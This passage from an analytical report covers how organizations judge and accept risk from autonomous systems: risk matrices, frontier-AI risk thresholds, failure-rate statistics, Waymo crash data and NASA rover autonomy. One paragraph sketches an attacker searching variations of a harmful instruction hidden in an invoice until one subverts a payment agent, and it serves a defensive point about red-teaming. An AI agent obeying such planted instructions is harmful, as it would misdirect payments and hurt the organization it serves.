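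The consultation closed on September 9, according to the law firm CMS. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarizes parliamentary papers, reports that the government expects the full framework by late 2027. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted that, as of June 2026, the UK had not listed any vehicle as automated under its older law.

### Grids of severity and probability

Many organizations lack the figures needed for either kind of rule. Instead, they assign each hazard a severity category and a probability category, then look up its risk rating in a grid called a risk matrix. The US military uses such ratings to decide how senior the person accepting the risk must be, so a wrong rating can leave the decision to someone at the wrong level.

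In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that these grids can rank risks wrongly. A simple matrix might divide probability at 50% and loss at $500,000, then rate a hazard low if both values are below those thresholds, medium if one is above and high if both are. It would rate a 40% chance of losing $400,000 as low and a 60% chance of losing $100,000 as medium, even though the expected loss is $160,000 in the first case and only $60,000 in the second.

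A single cell of a risk matrix contains risks of very different sizes, however the lines between cells are drawn. Hazards with the same expected loss lie along a curve, because a higher probability can offset a smaller loss, but the cells are rectangles.

Cox's argument needs only the rule that every hazard rated high should have a larger expected loss than every hazard rated low. If the least likely category extends down to zero probability, each of its cells includes hazards with almost no expected loss, so none of them can be rated high, not even the cell for the most severe outcomes. Rating rare catastrophes high therefore breaks the rule, but rating them lower may send a serious risk to a junior official.

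Risk matrices perform worst when the more severe hazards are less likely, and Cox showed that their ratings can then be worse than random. Autonomous systems may well fail this way, with frequent small errors and rare, very large ones.

A matrix seems adequate for deciding which hazards to study first, but it is a poor basis for accepting a risk near the limit. One fair defense of matrices is that organizations don't always want to rank hazards by expected loss. Dutch nuclear regulators, for example, deliberately treat one large accident as worse than several small ones. But the Dutch limit specifies how much worse, while a matrix leaves the weighting implicit in how someone colored the cells.

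### Whether more benefit should allow more risk

HSE's ceiling stays the same however useful the activity is. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr instead related acceptable risk to benefit. He assumed that the risks a society has lived with show which trade-offs it accepts, and compared accident statistics with estimates of economic benefit. The risk people accepted seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit went with about eight times the risk. People also seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from imposed ones.

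Starr's method infers acceptable risk from the risks people already live with, but people may live with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, about 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally considered current risks too high and saw little relationship between those risks and the benefits. But the risks they said they would accept did rise with the benefits. The results support Starr's general idea that people accept greater risks for greater benefits, more than they support his method or his estimate that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit.

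The more serious objection is that the people exposed to the risk may not benefit from it. Suppose delivery robots bring a company and its customers £10 million a year and do £2 million worth of harm to pedestrians. Society gains a net £8 million, but a pedestrian who never orders anything gets only the risk. The company could compensate pedestrians and still make a gain, but unless it does, its profit gives them no reason to accept more danger.

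A supporter of Starr's idea can answer that people bear the risk in some cases and benefit in others. A bystander to delivery robots may later be a patient in an automated ambulance, so allowing whatever brings a net gain could leave nearly everyone better off. This is plausible for road traffic, since almost everyone both uses the roads and is exposed to their risks, but much less plausible when the same neighborhood or group of workers bears the risk every time.

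The European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* accepts that safety has to be balanced against forgone benefits, but adds that society may also want to control risks that offend its sense of fairness. HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, which is consistent with this view because workers at least earn a wage from the activity. A reasonable rule would be to choose between options below the limit according to their benefit, and to raise the limit only for people who share in the benefit or have agreed to the risk.

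Koessler and colleagues argue that benefits should always count when a risk limit is set, and interpret the common advice to ignore benefits as applying only when the limit is used. If benefits also counted at that stage, every applicant could argue that its own project was valuable enough for an exception. Maritime regulators have tried to quantify the benefit. They used company revenue in aviation to estimate how much benefit to society outweighs the risk of one death, then applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances. Revenue also doesn't show who receives the benefit.

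### Numerical thresholds for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues proposed that developers of the most advanced AI models define risk thresholds, which are limits on how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, a threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage through cyberattacks. They suggested no figures for AI, and they think regulators should ideally set the thresholds, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

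A developer would then work backwards from the risk threshold. It would map how a model's abilities could lead to the harm and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. That level becomes a capability threshold, and the developer may not proceed with a model that reaches it until the safeguards are in place. Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because tests of what a model can do are much less uncertain than estimates of the harm it will cause.

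Like the error thresholds that GAO required, a risk threshold keeps a company from choosing its standard after the fact, but it also gives the company a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or having each assessor estimate only one step of the route to harm so that none estimates the total. They also concede that little incident data exists to estimate from, so they want the thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. For instance, an estimate above the threshold could require a developer to notify its board or run further tests.

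The baseline is also a problem here. For a harm that already exists, such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase a model causes. But if each company includes its competitors' models in the baseline, each can call its own addition small while the total keeps growing. If five companies each added one percentage point, they would all comply with a one-point limit, but the total would rise by five points.

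### The EU Code's acceptance criteria

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code covers systemic risks, the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. For each risk, the developer normally defines measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. The developer must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound.

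Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. The Code does require the developer to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate", so a developer can comply without stating a numerical limit.

The developer must also include a safety margin, to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people bypass. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This last requirement is particularly useful because it makes the developer commit in advance to what would count against its decision.

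The developer still chooses the level. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers it critical that developers at least define the tiers beforehand. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over and can't easily compare. She proposes a public taxonomy that would expose developers' choices, such as when to stop testing, without dictating them.

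The Code's measures on accepting risk do not mention benefit. A developer that thinks a model's benefits justify more risk can still define its risk tiers to reflect that view. Outsiders would then struggle to distinguish the developer's view of the benefits from its view of the danger. Requiring developers to state these views separately would make the trade-off visible.

Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards, have a model withdrawn and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests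 for information on August 24. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission can challenge a developer's reasons for accepting a risk, but the Code sets no numerical limit for judging them.

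## How much evidence a failure rate needs

A limit on risk is useful only if someone can show that the system stays within it. In the earlier example, where an uncaught error costs $5,000, the office should let its payment software act alone if the software gets fewer than about 0.13% of invoices wrong. A few hundred correct payments in a row would not show that the error rate is that low.

### The rule of three

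Suppose a system fails in a share p of its tasks, independently each time. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run this long would happen only 5% of the time. That means e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, and

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The office needs about 2,250 correct invoices in a row to show a rate below 0.13%. If an error cost $500 instead of $5,000, the break-even rate would be ten times higher and about 225 invoices would be enough.

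The true rate may be far below the bound, and good software can easily fail the test. Software with an error rate of 0.05% would get through 2,250 invoices without a mistake only about a third of the time. The office can plan a longer test that tolerates some errors. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 if the software makes one error and 6.3 if it makes two, so two errors in about 4,700 invoices would support the same conclusion. The office has to set the length of the test and the number of permitted errors beforehand. If it keeps restarting the count until it gets a clean run, it will eventually approve bad software.

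The rule also holds only if auditors recognize every failure. If they detect only 60%, a clean run bounds only the rate of failures they can detect, and the bound on p rises to 3/(0.6 × n), or 5/n. The office would then need 50,000 clean trials instead of 30,000 to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. The trials must also resemble the work the system will do, and the system must stay the same throughout.

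### Test miles and crash records

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organization RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google's self-driving cars, later Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

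Injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so Kalra and Paddock thought that a few million miles could be enough to test the injury rate. Waymo now reports far more than that, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison over an earlier period. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports for that study, *Rise of the machines*, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

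| Injury crashes | Waymo's comparison | Teoh and colleagues' comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Human comparator | All drivers, weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives most | All drivers in the same urban areas and years |
| Human rate per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
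| Reduction | 82% | 81% |
| 95% confidence interval | About 79% to 85%, calculated from Waymo's counts | 68% to 89% |

The two reductions are nearly equal even though the human rates differ by a factor of 2.5, which makes it less likely that either method created the result. For crashes of every severity, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 68%, with an interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With only three events, the interval for that reduction is roughly 85% to 99%.

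The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human injury-crash rate there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Much of the gap probably arises because Waymo weights its figure toward the busy districts it serves and adds an allowance for unreported crashes. Waymo reports that its cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Comparing Waymo's own count with the lower human rate is unfair, but it still shows about 47% fewer.

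Both comparisons use average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo points out that nobody has the mileage figures needed to calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers. Also, nearly half of the driverless Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag deployed, which don't depend on whether anyone was in its car, fell by a similar amount.

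These results apply only to Waymo. Other companies do not publish enough mileage to calculate a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that reports crashes to the federal government, so it compares the mix of crash types instead of rates.

Neither comparison settles whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one over that distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have had a one-in-three chance of the same record. Waymo acknowledges that it still has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. Its total mileage is close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure applies to a single unchanging system with no deaths, and Waymo has changed its software many times. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving cars, estimated in The New Republic's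 *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that settling the question will take a billion miles.

### Software that must almost never fail

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a car. Regulators have long expected critical aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without such a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system or 340 years for a thousand copies tested in parallel.

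Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered an assessor who starts with no view about the failure rate, treating every value as equally plausible, and then sees t hours without a failure. The chance of a further s hours without one is t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%, and raising that chance to 99% would take 99,000 failure-free hours. An assessor who claims much more confidence than this must have had strong reasons to trust the software before testing it, and must support those reasons with separate evidence.

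*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined two apparent ways to avoid the lengthy testing needed to confirm a very low failure rate. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but confirming the extrapolation takes just as much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, which then vote on the output. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 hours, and their failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But experiments had found that separately written programs fail on the same inputs more often than independence predicts, and proving independence at such low rates runs into the same testing problem.

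Software can be reliable even if both arguments are correct. Aircraft software has a good record, and the people who approve it also rely on its design and on how its developers worked. It is harder to judge an AI agent this way, because its developers train the underlying model and cannot trace most of its behavior to code they wrote.

### What agent benchmarks measure

Agents' failure rates are still far higher than the ones that worried Butler and Finelli. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder software tasks, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

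This is remarkable progress, but an accounts department would want to know the horizon at 99% or 99.99% reliability. If failures came at a constant rate through a task, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 99% of tasks that take a person about 23 minutes, and 99.99% of tasks that take about 14 seconds. These figures may be too high. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, had a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% reliability and about one hour at 80%, where a constant failure rate would have predicted 4.7 hours.

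METR expects the horizon at higher reliability to grow along a similar trend, so tasks that are now too long for agents to do unsupervised may soon become feasible. An organization still has to measure the horizon's length for itself and decide what counts as a failure. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. But an agent that stops and reports that it can't finish has failed the task without doing much harm.

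Software with a high score can also be inconsistent. Suppose an office's payment software handles 98% of a set of test invoices correctly on a single try. If it always fails on the same invoices, it will always get the rest right, and the office can look for what the failures have in common. If its errors are random, it will get only about 82% of the invoices right on all ten of ten tries. The office should therefore test each kind of invoice repeatedly and with small changes. Even a perfect score on 500 tests can only show an error rate below about 0.6%.

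### Changes that weaken earlier evidence

Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials restarts at zero with each new version of a system. Some of the old evidence usually remains relevant, but nobody can tell how much without knowing what the change affected. In December 2025, Waymo issued a software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* recounts that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo's fleet was growing, so the fix may have had some effect, but it did not end the problem.

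Vendors often replace the models that AI agents run on. An office that processes 2,000 invoices a week needs 15 weeks to collect 30,000 trials, and the vendor may change the model before then. The office should ask for advance notice and the option to keep the old version, and rerun a fixed set of tests before switching.

A failure rate can be just as misleading when the setting changes. Waymo's record on city streets was excellent, but it was a poor guide to freeway driving. The 271.3 million miles in that record exclude freeways, where Waymo had driven too little for a comparison. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's freeway service as "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars repeatedly entered construction zones, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series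 Of Incidents*). Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over closed freeway lanes and a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

The rule of three does not hold against an adversary, because it assumes that failures occur by chance. Suppose a harmful instruction hidden in an invoice works on an agent in one of every 10,000 random variations. An ordinary supplier will probably never send one that works. But by the same arithmetic as the rule of three, an attacker who can try 30,000 variations has a 95% chance of finding one, and can send it to every office that runs the same agent. Organizations therefore need people who deliberately try to break the system, and even then a failed attack shows only that those people did not succeed with the time and tools they had.

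### Simulation, silent running and safety cases

Simulation can produce more trials than any organization could run in reality, including dangerous ones, and it is particularly good at finding failures. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track. The system showed only 6 of the 14 competencies assessed and crashed about 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed dangerous situations that nobody had known about.

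A good result in simulation is harder to interpret. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But people had caused all of these crashes, so the exercise could not reveal crashes that only a machine would cause. Any simulation, including the digital twin that engineers use to check a rover's route, also omits whatever its builders didn't know to include.

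In silent running, the system records what it would do while people do the work. This provides realistic trials without exposing anyone to the system's mistakes, though someone still has to establish the right answer, as experts did in the trial of an autonomous retinal screening device. Silent running suits single decisions, such as whether to pay an invoice. It is less informative about an agent that works over many steps, because a person's action determines what happens next, so the organization never sees how the agent would deal with the results of its own mistakes. It also provides little evidence about how the system would handle attacks, because fraudsters have little reason to target software that can't yet pay anyone.

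A safety case combines such evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its safety case, Waymo starts with the goal of no unreasonable risk, breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and assesses the evidence for each claim. The company judges whether a new configuration is safe enough before releasing it, and later uses its crash statistics to check the process. A well-made case helps an acceptance authority see which claims rest on tests, which rest on assumptions, and what to review after a change.

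A safety case cannot show that the company thought of every hazard. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes despite its safety process, so the company either missed that hazard or accepted evidence that was too weak. Outside reviewers can look for such gaps, but they may overlook the same things the company did.

An organization that can never gather enough evidence can reduce what it has to prove. The office could cap automatic payments so that no error costs more than $500, which cuts the number of clean invoices it needs from 2,250 to 225. It could also add a separate check on bank account numbers, but it would have to test the check and the payment system together before assuming that they fail independently.

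## How space agencies approve onboard autonomy

A lander makes only one landing, so engineers cannot show in advance that its software is reliable enough by counting successful trials. NASA therefore approves onboard autonomy by comparing it with the alternatives, testing it on Earth and holding one named person accountable for the residual risk.

### From alternatives to a signature

NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (NPR 8000.4C) sets out the process. NASA's list of directives lists it as effective from April 19, 2022 to April 19, 2027, so it is the current version. It replaced version B, from December 2017.

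NASA defines risk as the potential to fall short of stated objectives, including safety, cost, schedule and technical objectives such as the amount of data a mission collects. A rover that lands safely at a site of little scientific interest can still fall short of its objectives, so the cautious option also carries risk.

Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues (2024), in *NASA Risk Management Handbook*, divide the decision into six steps:

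1. Identify the objectives and performance measures.
2. Identify the alternatives.
3. Analyze the risks of each alternative.
4. Prepare the technical basis for a discussion.
5. Deliberate.
6. Select an alternative, accept its risk and document the reasons.

A performance measure is a quantity that shows how well an option meets an objective. For a landing, the measures might be the chance of touching down safely, the scientific value of the site and the cost. In NASA's example, a science module should weigh 50 kg, and the team building it might agree to refer the decision upwards if the probability of exceeding that weight passes a set level. The handbook has a section headed "Risk Minimization Is Not a Performance Objective", which is sensible, since an agency that sought only to minimize the risk of losing a rover would never launch one.

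At NASA, a single accountable person, such as the project manager, makes the final decision to accept risk. The manager signs a form that records the case for proceeding, the assumptions behind it, the total risk and the reasons for accepting that risk. Technical Authorities, the officials responsible for engineering, safety or health, then state whether the case is sound, the manager has the authority to accept the risk, and the risk is acceptable. If one of them disagrees, the decision moves up a level. Even if they all agree, the manager must report the decision one level up, because accepted risks accumulate.

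NASA also treats decisions such as waiving a safety requirement or dropping a promised flight test as risk acceptances, even if nobody called them that. Without this rule, a manager who could not get a signature for a risky system could instead relax the requirement the system failed to meet.

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which Caltech manages for NASA, runs the Perseverance rover on Mars. NASA's requirements bind JPL only as far as its contract specifies, and the rover's team made its most important decision about autonomy in 2016, before version B or C existed. That decision is still a good test of the method because it had several real alternatives, and someone later quantified two of them.

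### Landing at Jezero

Scientists wanted to explore Jezero Crater because it once held water that might have supported life. According to *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance*, a large fraction of the landing site was covered by hazards such as cliffs, rocks and dune fields that a rover could not escape. Like Deep Impact, the craft was too far from Earth for controllers to steer it.

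Terrain-relative navigation allows the craft to steer itself. During the descent, a camera photographs the ground and a computer matches the pictures to a map made from orbit. According to JPL, the computer first matches 15 landmarks across three images, then up to 150 in each image. *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System* (Johnson, 2021) reports that about ten seconds of matching reduces the error in the craft's position from 3.2 km to 40 m. The onboard software then compares the predicted landing point with a map of known hazards. NASA explains that if the point is too dangerous, the craft flies to the safest one it can reach.

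Flight tests on a small rocket in 2014 helped the technology get approved, according to JPL. NASA's *Terrain Relative Navigation* says the project adopted the technology in 2016 after noting that it was low-risk and had a clear scientific benefit. The project had also considered doing without it. A draft timeline published by NASA (2023) lists two questions for a 2015 workshop: whether enough sites that did not need the technology had sufficient scientific merit and, if not, whether the technology was required.

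In JPL's *Landing NASA's Mars 2020 Rover with Terrain Relative Navigation* (2019), Swati Mohan of the landing team, which was going to use terrain relative navigation, estimated the chance of a safe landing at Jezero as 80% to 85% without the system and 99% with it. The project had adopted the system three years before her estimate.

By these figures, the system cut the chance of losing the rover from 15–20% to 1%, a drop of 14 to 19 percentage points. If, for illustration, a working rover at Jezero were worth $2 billion, the average gain would be $280 million to $380 million, minus the cost of the system.

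However, mission planners had previously considered Jezero crater too hazardous, so without the system they would probably have sent the rover somewhere safer. NASA has not published landing odds for such a site, so the table below assumes a 99% chance of landing safely at the alternative site without the system. It counts a successful mission at Jezero as worth 100 points.

| Alternative without the system | Expected value | Gain from landing at Jezero with the system |
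|---|---|---|
| Jezero, unaided | 80 to 85 | 14 to 19 |
| Safer site with 95% of Jezero's scientific value | 94 | 5 |
| Safer site with 80% of its value | 79 | 20 |
| Safer site with half its value | 50 | 50 |

The system's benefit therefore depends less on the landing odds than on how much better Jezero was than the best site that was safe without the system. If that site was nearly as good, the system's cost and complexity might have outweighed the small gain, but if it was much worse, the gain was larger than the comparison with an unaided landing suggests.

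At the 2015 workshop, scientists voted by giving each site five, three or one points on each of several scientific criteria. Those scores can rank the sites, but a site with half the points does not necessarily have half the scientific value.

The system also widened the choice of sites. *The science process for selecting the landing site* (2018) reports that, for the first time, engineering limits on elevation and latitude had little influence on which sites were viable. The project considered more than 30 candidates and judged the vast majority on scientific merit. According to Aerospace America, landing lead Allen Chen told a workshop that all eight sites then under review were acceptable for landing and that greater precision allowed more daring choices. NASA's associate administrator for science made the final choice.

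The added risk was that terrain navigation might spoil a landing that would otherwise have succeeded. Its designers reduced this risk by adding it to the landing system that had worked for the Curiosity rover in 2012. Johnson describes the connection between the two systems as simple enough that it "does no harm", and notes that the craft could still land without terrain navigation.

As a rough calculation, suppose the system fails to find the craft's position in one landing out of 20, and the 99% estimate applies to the other 19. If the craft falls back to landing without the system after such a failure, its overall chance of landing safely is about 98%. If every such failure destroyed the craft, the chance would be about 94%.

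The fallback does not help if the system computes a wrong position without detecting the error. To guard against this, the software discards landmark matches that are inconsistent with the others. The engineers also set operating limits, including a Sun between 25 and 55 degrees above the horizon and a descent speed between 60 and 115 meters per second. They tested the system on a helicopter over Mars-like terrain, on the flight hardware and in thousands of simulated landings. The 99% estimate presumably rests mostly on the simulations, which are limited as evidence.

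Perseverance landed safely on February 18, 2021, within 5 m of the point the system had selected, according to JPL. *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy* gives the requirement as 60 m. The safe landing is weak evidence for the 99% estimate, since an unaided craft would probably have survived too. The accuracy is better evidence that the navigation worked as designed.

### How much of the driving is autonomous

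Driving gives engineers repeated trials, unlike landing. *Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, reports that Perseverance had covered over 42.3 km of commanded driving by December 11, 2025. IFLScience puts the distance driven by that date at 39.96 km.

Maimone and colleagues state that the rover did over 90% of its driving autonomously, but their breakdown gives a lower figure for the mode in which it steers around obstacles.

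| Driving mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full avoidance | Maps the terrain and steers around hazards and forbidden zones | 31.86 km | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Maps the terrain but stops at an obstacle | 0.26 km | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth, whatever its terrain images show | 9.91 km | 23.4% |

The gap remains when driving is measured by time instead of distance, since full avoidance accounts for about 74% of the driving hours. The larger figure probably includes drives on which the rover mapped the terrain but did not use the map to steer. Maimone and colleagues count this mapping as onboard terrain analysis in their charts. To reach 90%, the rover would have to have mapped the terrain on about 6 km of the 9.9 km of unguarded driving.

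The 75% figure is the better measure of autonomy because it covers the driving in which the rover could choose a different path from the one people sent. On the other drives, people chose the entire path, even though nobody could watch the rover follow it.

Autonomy helps rovers cover ground considerably faster. Perseverance passed Curiosity's total distance in a third of the time. It was helped by a second computer that processes images while the rover moves, and by a plan that allowed long drives between sampling sites. On June 19, 2025, it drove 411.7 m in one Martian day, or sol, and chose its own path for 403 m. The record before Perseverance was 219 m, set by Opportunity in 2005.

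The rover's navigation software detects rocks and steep slopes well, but NASA explains that it does not detect sand by itself, so human planners mark sandy areas as keep-out zones before the drive.

### When engineers relax a limit

Perseverance landed with cautious limits on autonomous driving. Its navigation software could not plan routes over slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on a test rover's worst performance in pure sand. This limit allowed nearly all the driving the team wanted on the crater floor for three years. Then, for about two months in 2024, the ground was too steep or too rocky for the rover to drive autonomously at all.

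A team reviewed the limits and used simulations to check that changes such as a higher maximum tilt would not harm overall performance. It also proposed software changes, but engineers could not finish testing them because the test rover on Earth had lost some of its motors to a separate durability test. JPL still installed the update on schedule in August 2025. It tested only the driving changes that it could not switch off and left the other new features disabled until their tests were complete. This staged authorization allowed JPL to delay the untested features without delaying the whole update.

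On sol 1347, in December 2024, planners relaxed a fault check for a different reason. The rover uses visual odometry, which tracks features in successive images, to measure how far it has moved and detect when its wheels are slipping. The measurement had succeeded 99.83% of the time over the mission, but the rover had reached ground so featureless that the software often found nothing to track. Repeated failures triggered the fault protection and stopped two drives.

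The planners switched off the standard response to these failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 m. They relied on a design specification that the rover can still free itself after slipping for 20 m without moving forward, so the new check limited undetected slipping to what the rover could recover from. The interval equaled that limit, which left no margin if the specification was too optimistic. The planners were also reassured because the ground had been firm on the previous drives. Measurements kept failing for the first 26 m, until the rover reached ground with more features and the system worked normally.

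This risk was reasonable to accept because the original check stopped the rover whenever it lacked information, even when nothing suggested that it was stuck, and the planners kept a weaker check tied to a physical limit. The episode also shows that average failure rates can be misleading. The mission had 42% of its visual odometry failures on the featureless stretch, which was 75 m long, less than 0.2% of the distance driven.

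### The routes Claude planned

In December 2025, JPL tried using AI for an earlier step, planning the rover's route. Human planners normally study images and set waypoints for the rover to follow, usually no more than 100 m apart. Anthropic's AI model Claude did this for two drives, which JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) lists as 210 m on December 8 and 246 m on December 10.

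Claude analyzed images and slope data from orbit, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and drew a continuous route. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the route from ten-meter segments, criticized and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

JPL then ran the commands through a digital twin, a virtual replica of the rover, and checked over 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. Engineers also reviewed the route and adjusted it in one place, where ground-level images showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly than the orbital images did. Claude had not seen the ground-level images. During the second drive, the rover also evaluated its own alternative paths between waypoints.

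JPL states that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", while Anthropic reports that engineers made minor changes. Both accounts can be true if JPL means only the first draft. In either case, humans supervised the operation.

The correction shows the value of a reviewer who has information the system lacks, because the digital twin could not be relied on to reveal a ripple missing from its terrain data.

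The expected benefit also differs from that of autonomy on Mars. Claude worked on Earth, where a person could have done the same job, so the gain is mainly in staff time. According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that the method will halve the time spent planning routes. JPL has reason to want this saving, since Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the team that operates the rover's robotic systems between September 2024 and December 2025, and that JPL could replace only 40% of them because of budget cuts. But a smaller team also has fewer people to review the routes, and the method saves less time if reviewers have to repeat much of the planning.

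Two successful drives are very little evidence of reliability. Even if Claude had planned both without any correction, they would rule out only failure rates above about 78% at 95% confidence. But the drives justify more supervised trials, in which JPL could count how often engineers change a route and assess how serious the errors would have been if left uncorrected.

### Remote Agent and DART

NASA had tried to give software a much larger role in the 1990s. Its Ames Research Center and JPL developed Remote Agent, which could turn general goals into a plan, carry it out and diagnose faults. The developers intended it to run Deep Space 1, a probe that tested new technologies, but in 1997, as development fell behind, the project reduced Remote Agent to an experiment lasting a few days. More conventional software, adapted from the Mars Pathfinder mission, flew the spacecraft the rest of the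 time.

Remote Agent took control in May 1999. It worked at first, but then failed to switch off the ion engine as planned because two parts of the program were each waiting for the other. This timing fault had not appeared in ground tests. Controllers ended the run, and the team met its remaining objectives in a shorter second run a few days later. Before the flight, NASA researchers had found the same kind of fault in another part of the code by mathematically checking the program's possible states.

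Giving Remote Agent a smaller role now looks like a good decision. The project still learned how the software behaved in space, and the fault interrupted an experiment instead of disabling the system that ran the whole mission. But the project also gave up most of the benefit that Remote Agent's developers had promised, because a few days of autonomy could not save much work on the ground.

DART, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, had no such protection. (NASA later used the same acronym for a spacecraft that deliberately struck an asteroid.) In April 2005 the $110 million craft was supposed to approach an old communications satellite and maneuver around it without human guidance. According to NASA's public summary of the mishap investigation, the first eight hours went largely to plan, but DART then used fuel much faster than expected. About 11 hours into the 24-hour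 mission, it bumped into the satellite, and less than four minutes later it began to retire itself because it had almost no fuel left.

DART's navigation software repeatedly restarted its calculation because its estimated position disagreed with its measurements. Each restart brought in a speed measurement from a satellite-navigation receiver whose known error the team had not corrected. Tests before launch missed the problem because the simulated receiver measured speed perfectly. The collision-avoidance system could not prevent the impact because it relied on the same faulty navigation data.

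Controllers noticed problems during the flight but could do nothing, because DART could not receive commands from the ground. Unlike in Perseverance's landing, this was a design choice, since DART was in Earth orbit, where some human intervention would have been possible. The designers could have tested full autonomy and still kept a command to stop the approach. Leaving it out made the spacecraft simpler and cheaper, but it added risk with no other obvious benefit.

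### Why managers refuse, and how engineers reply

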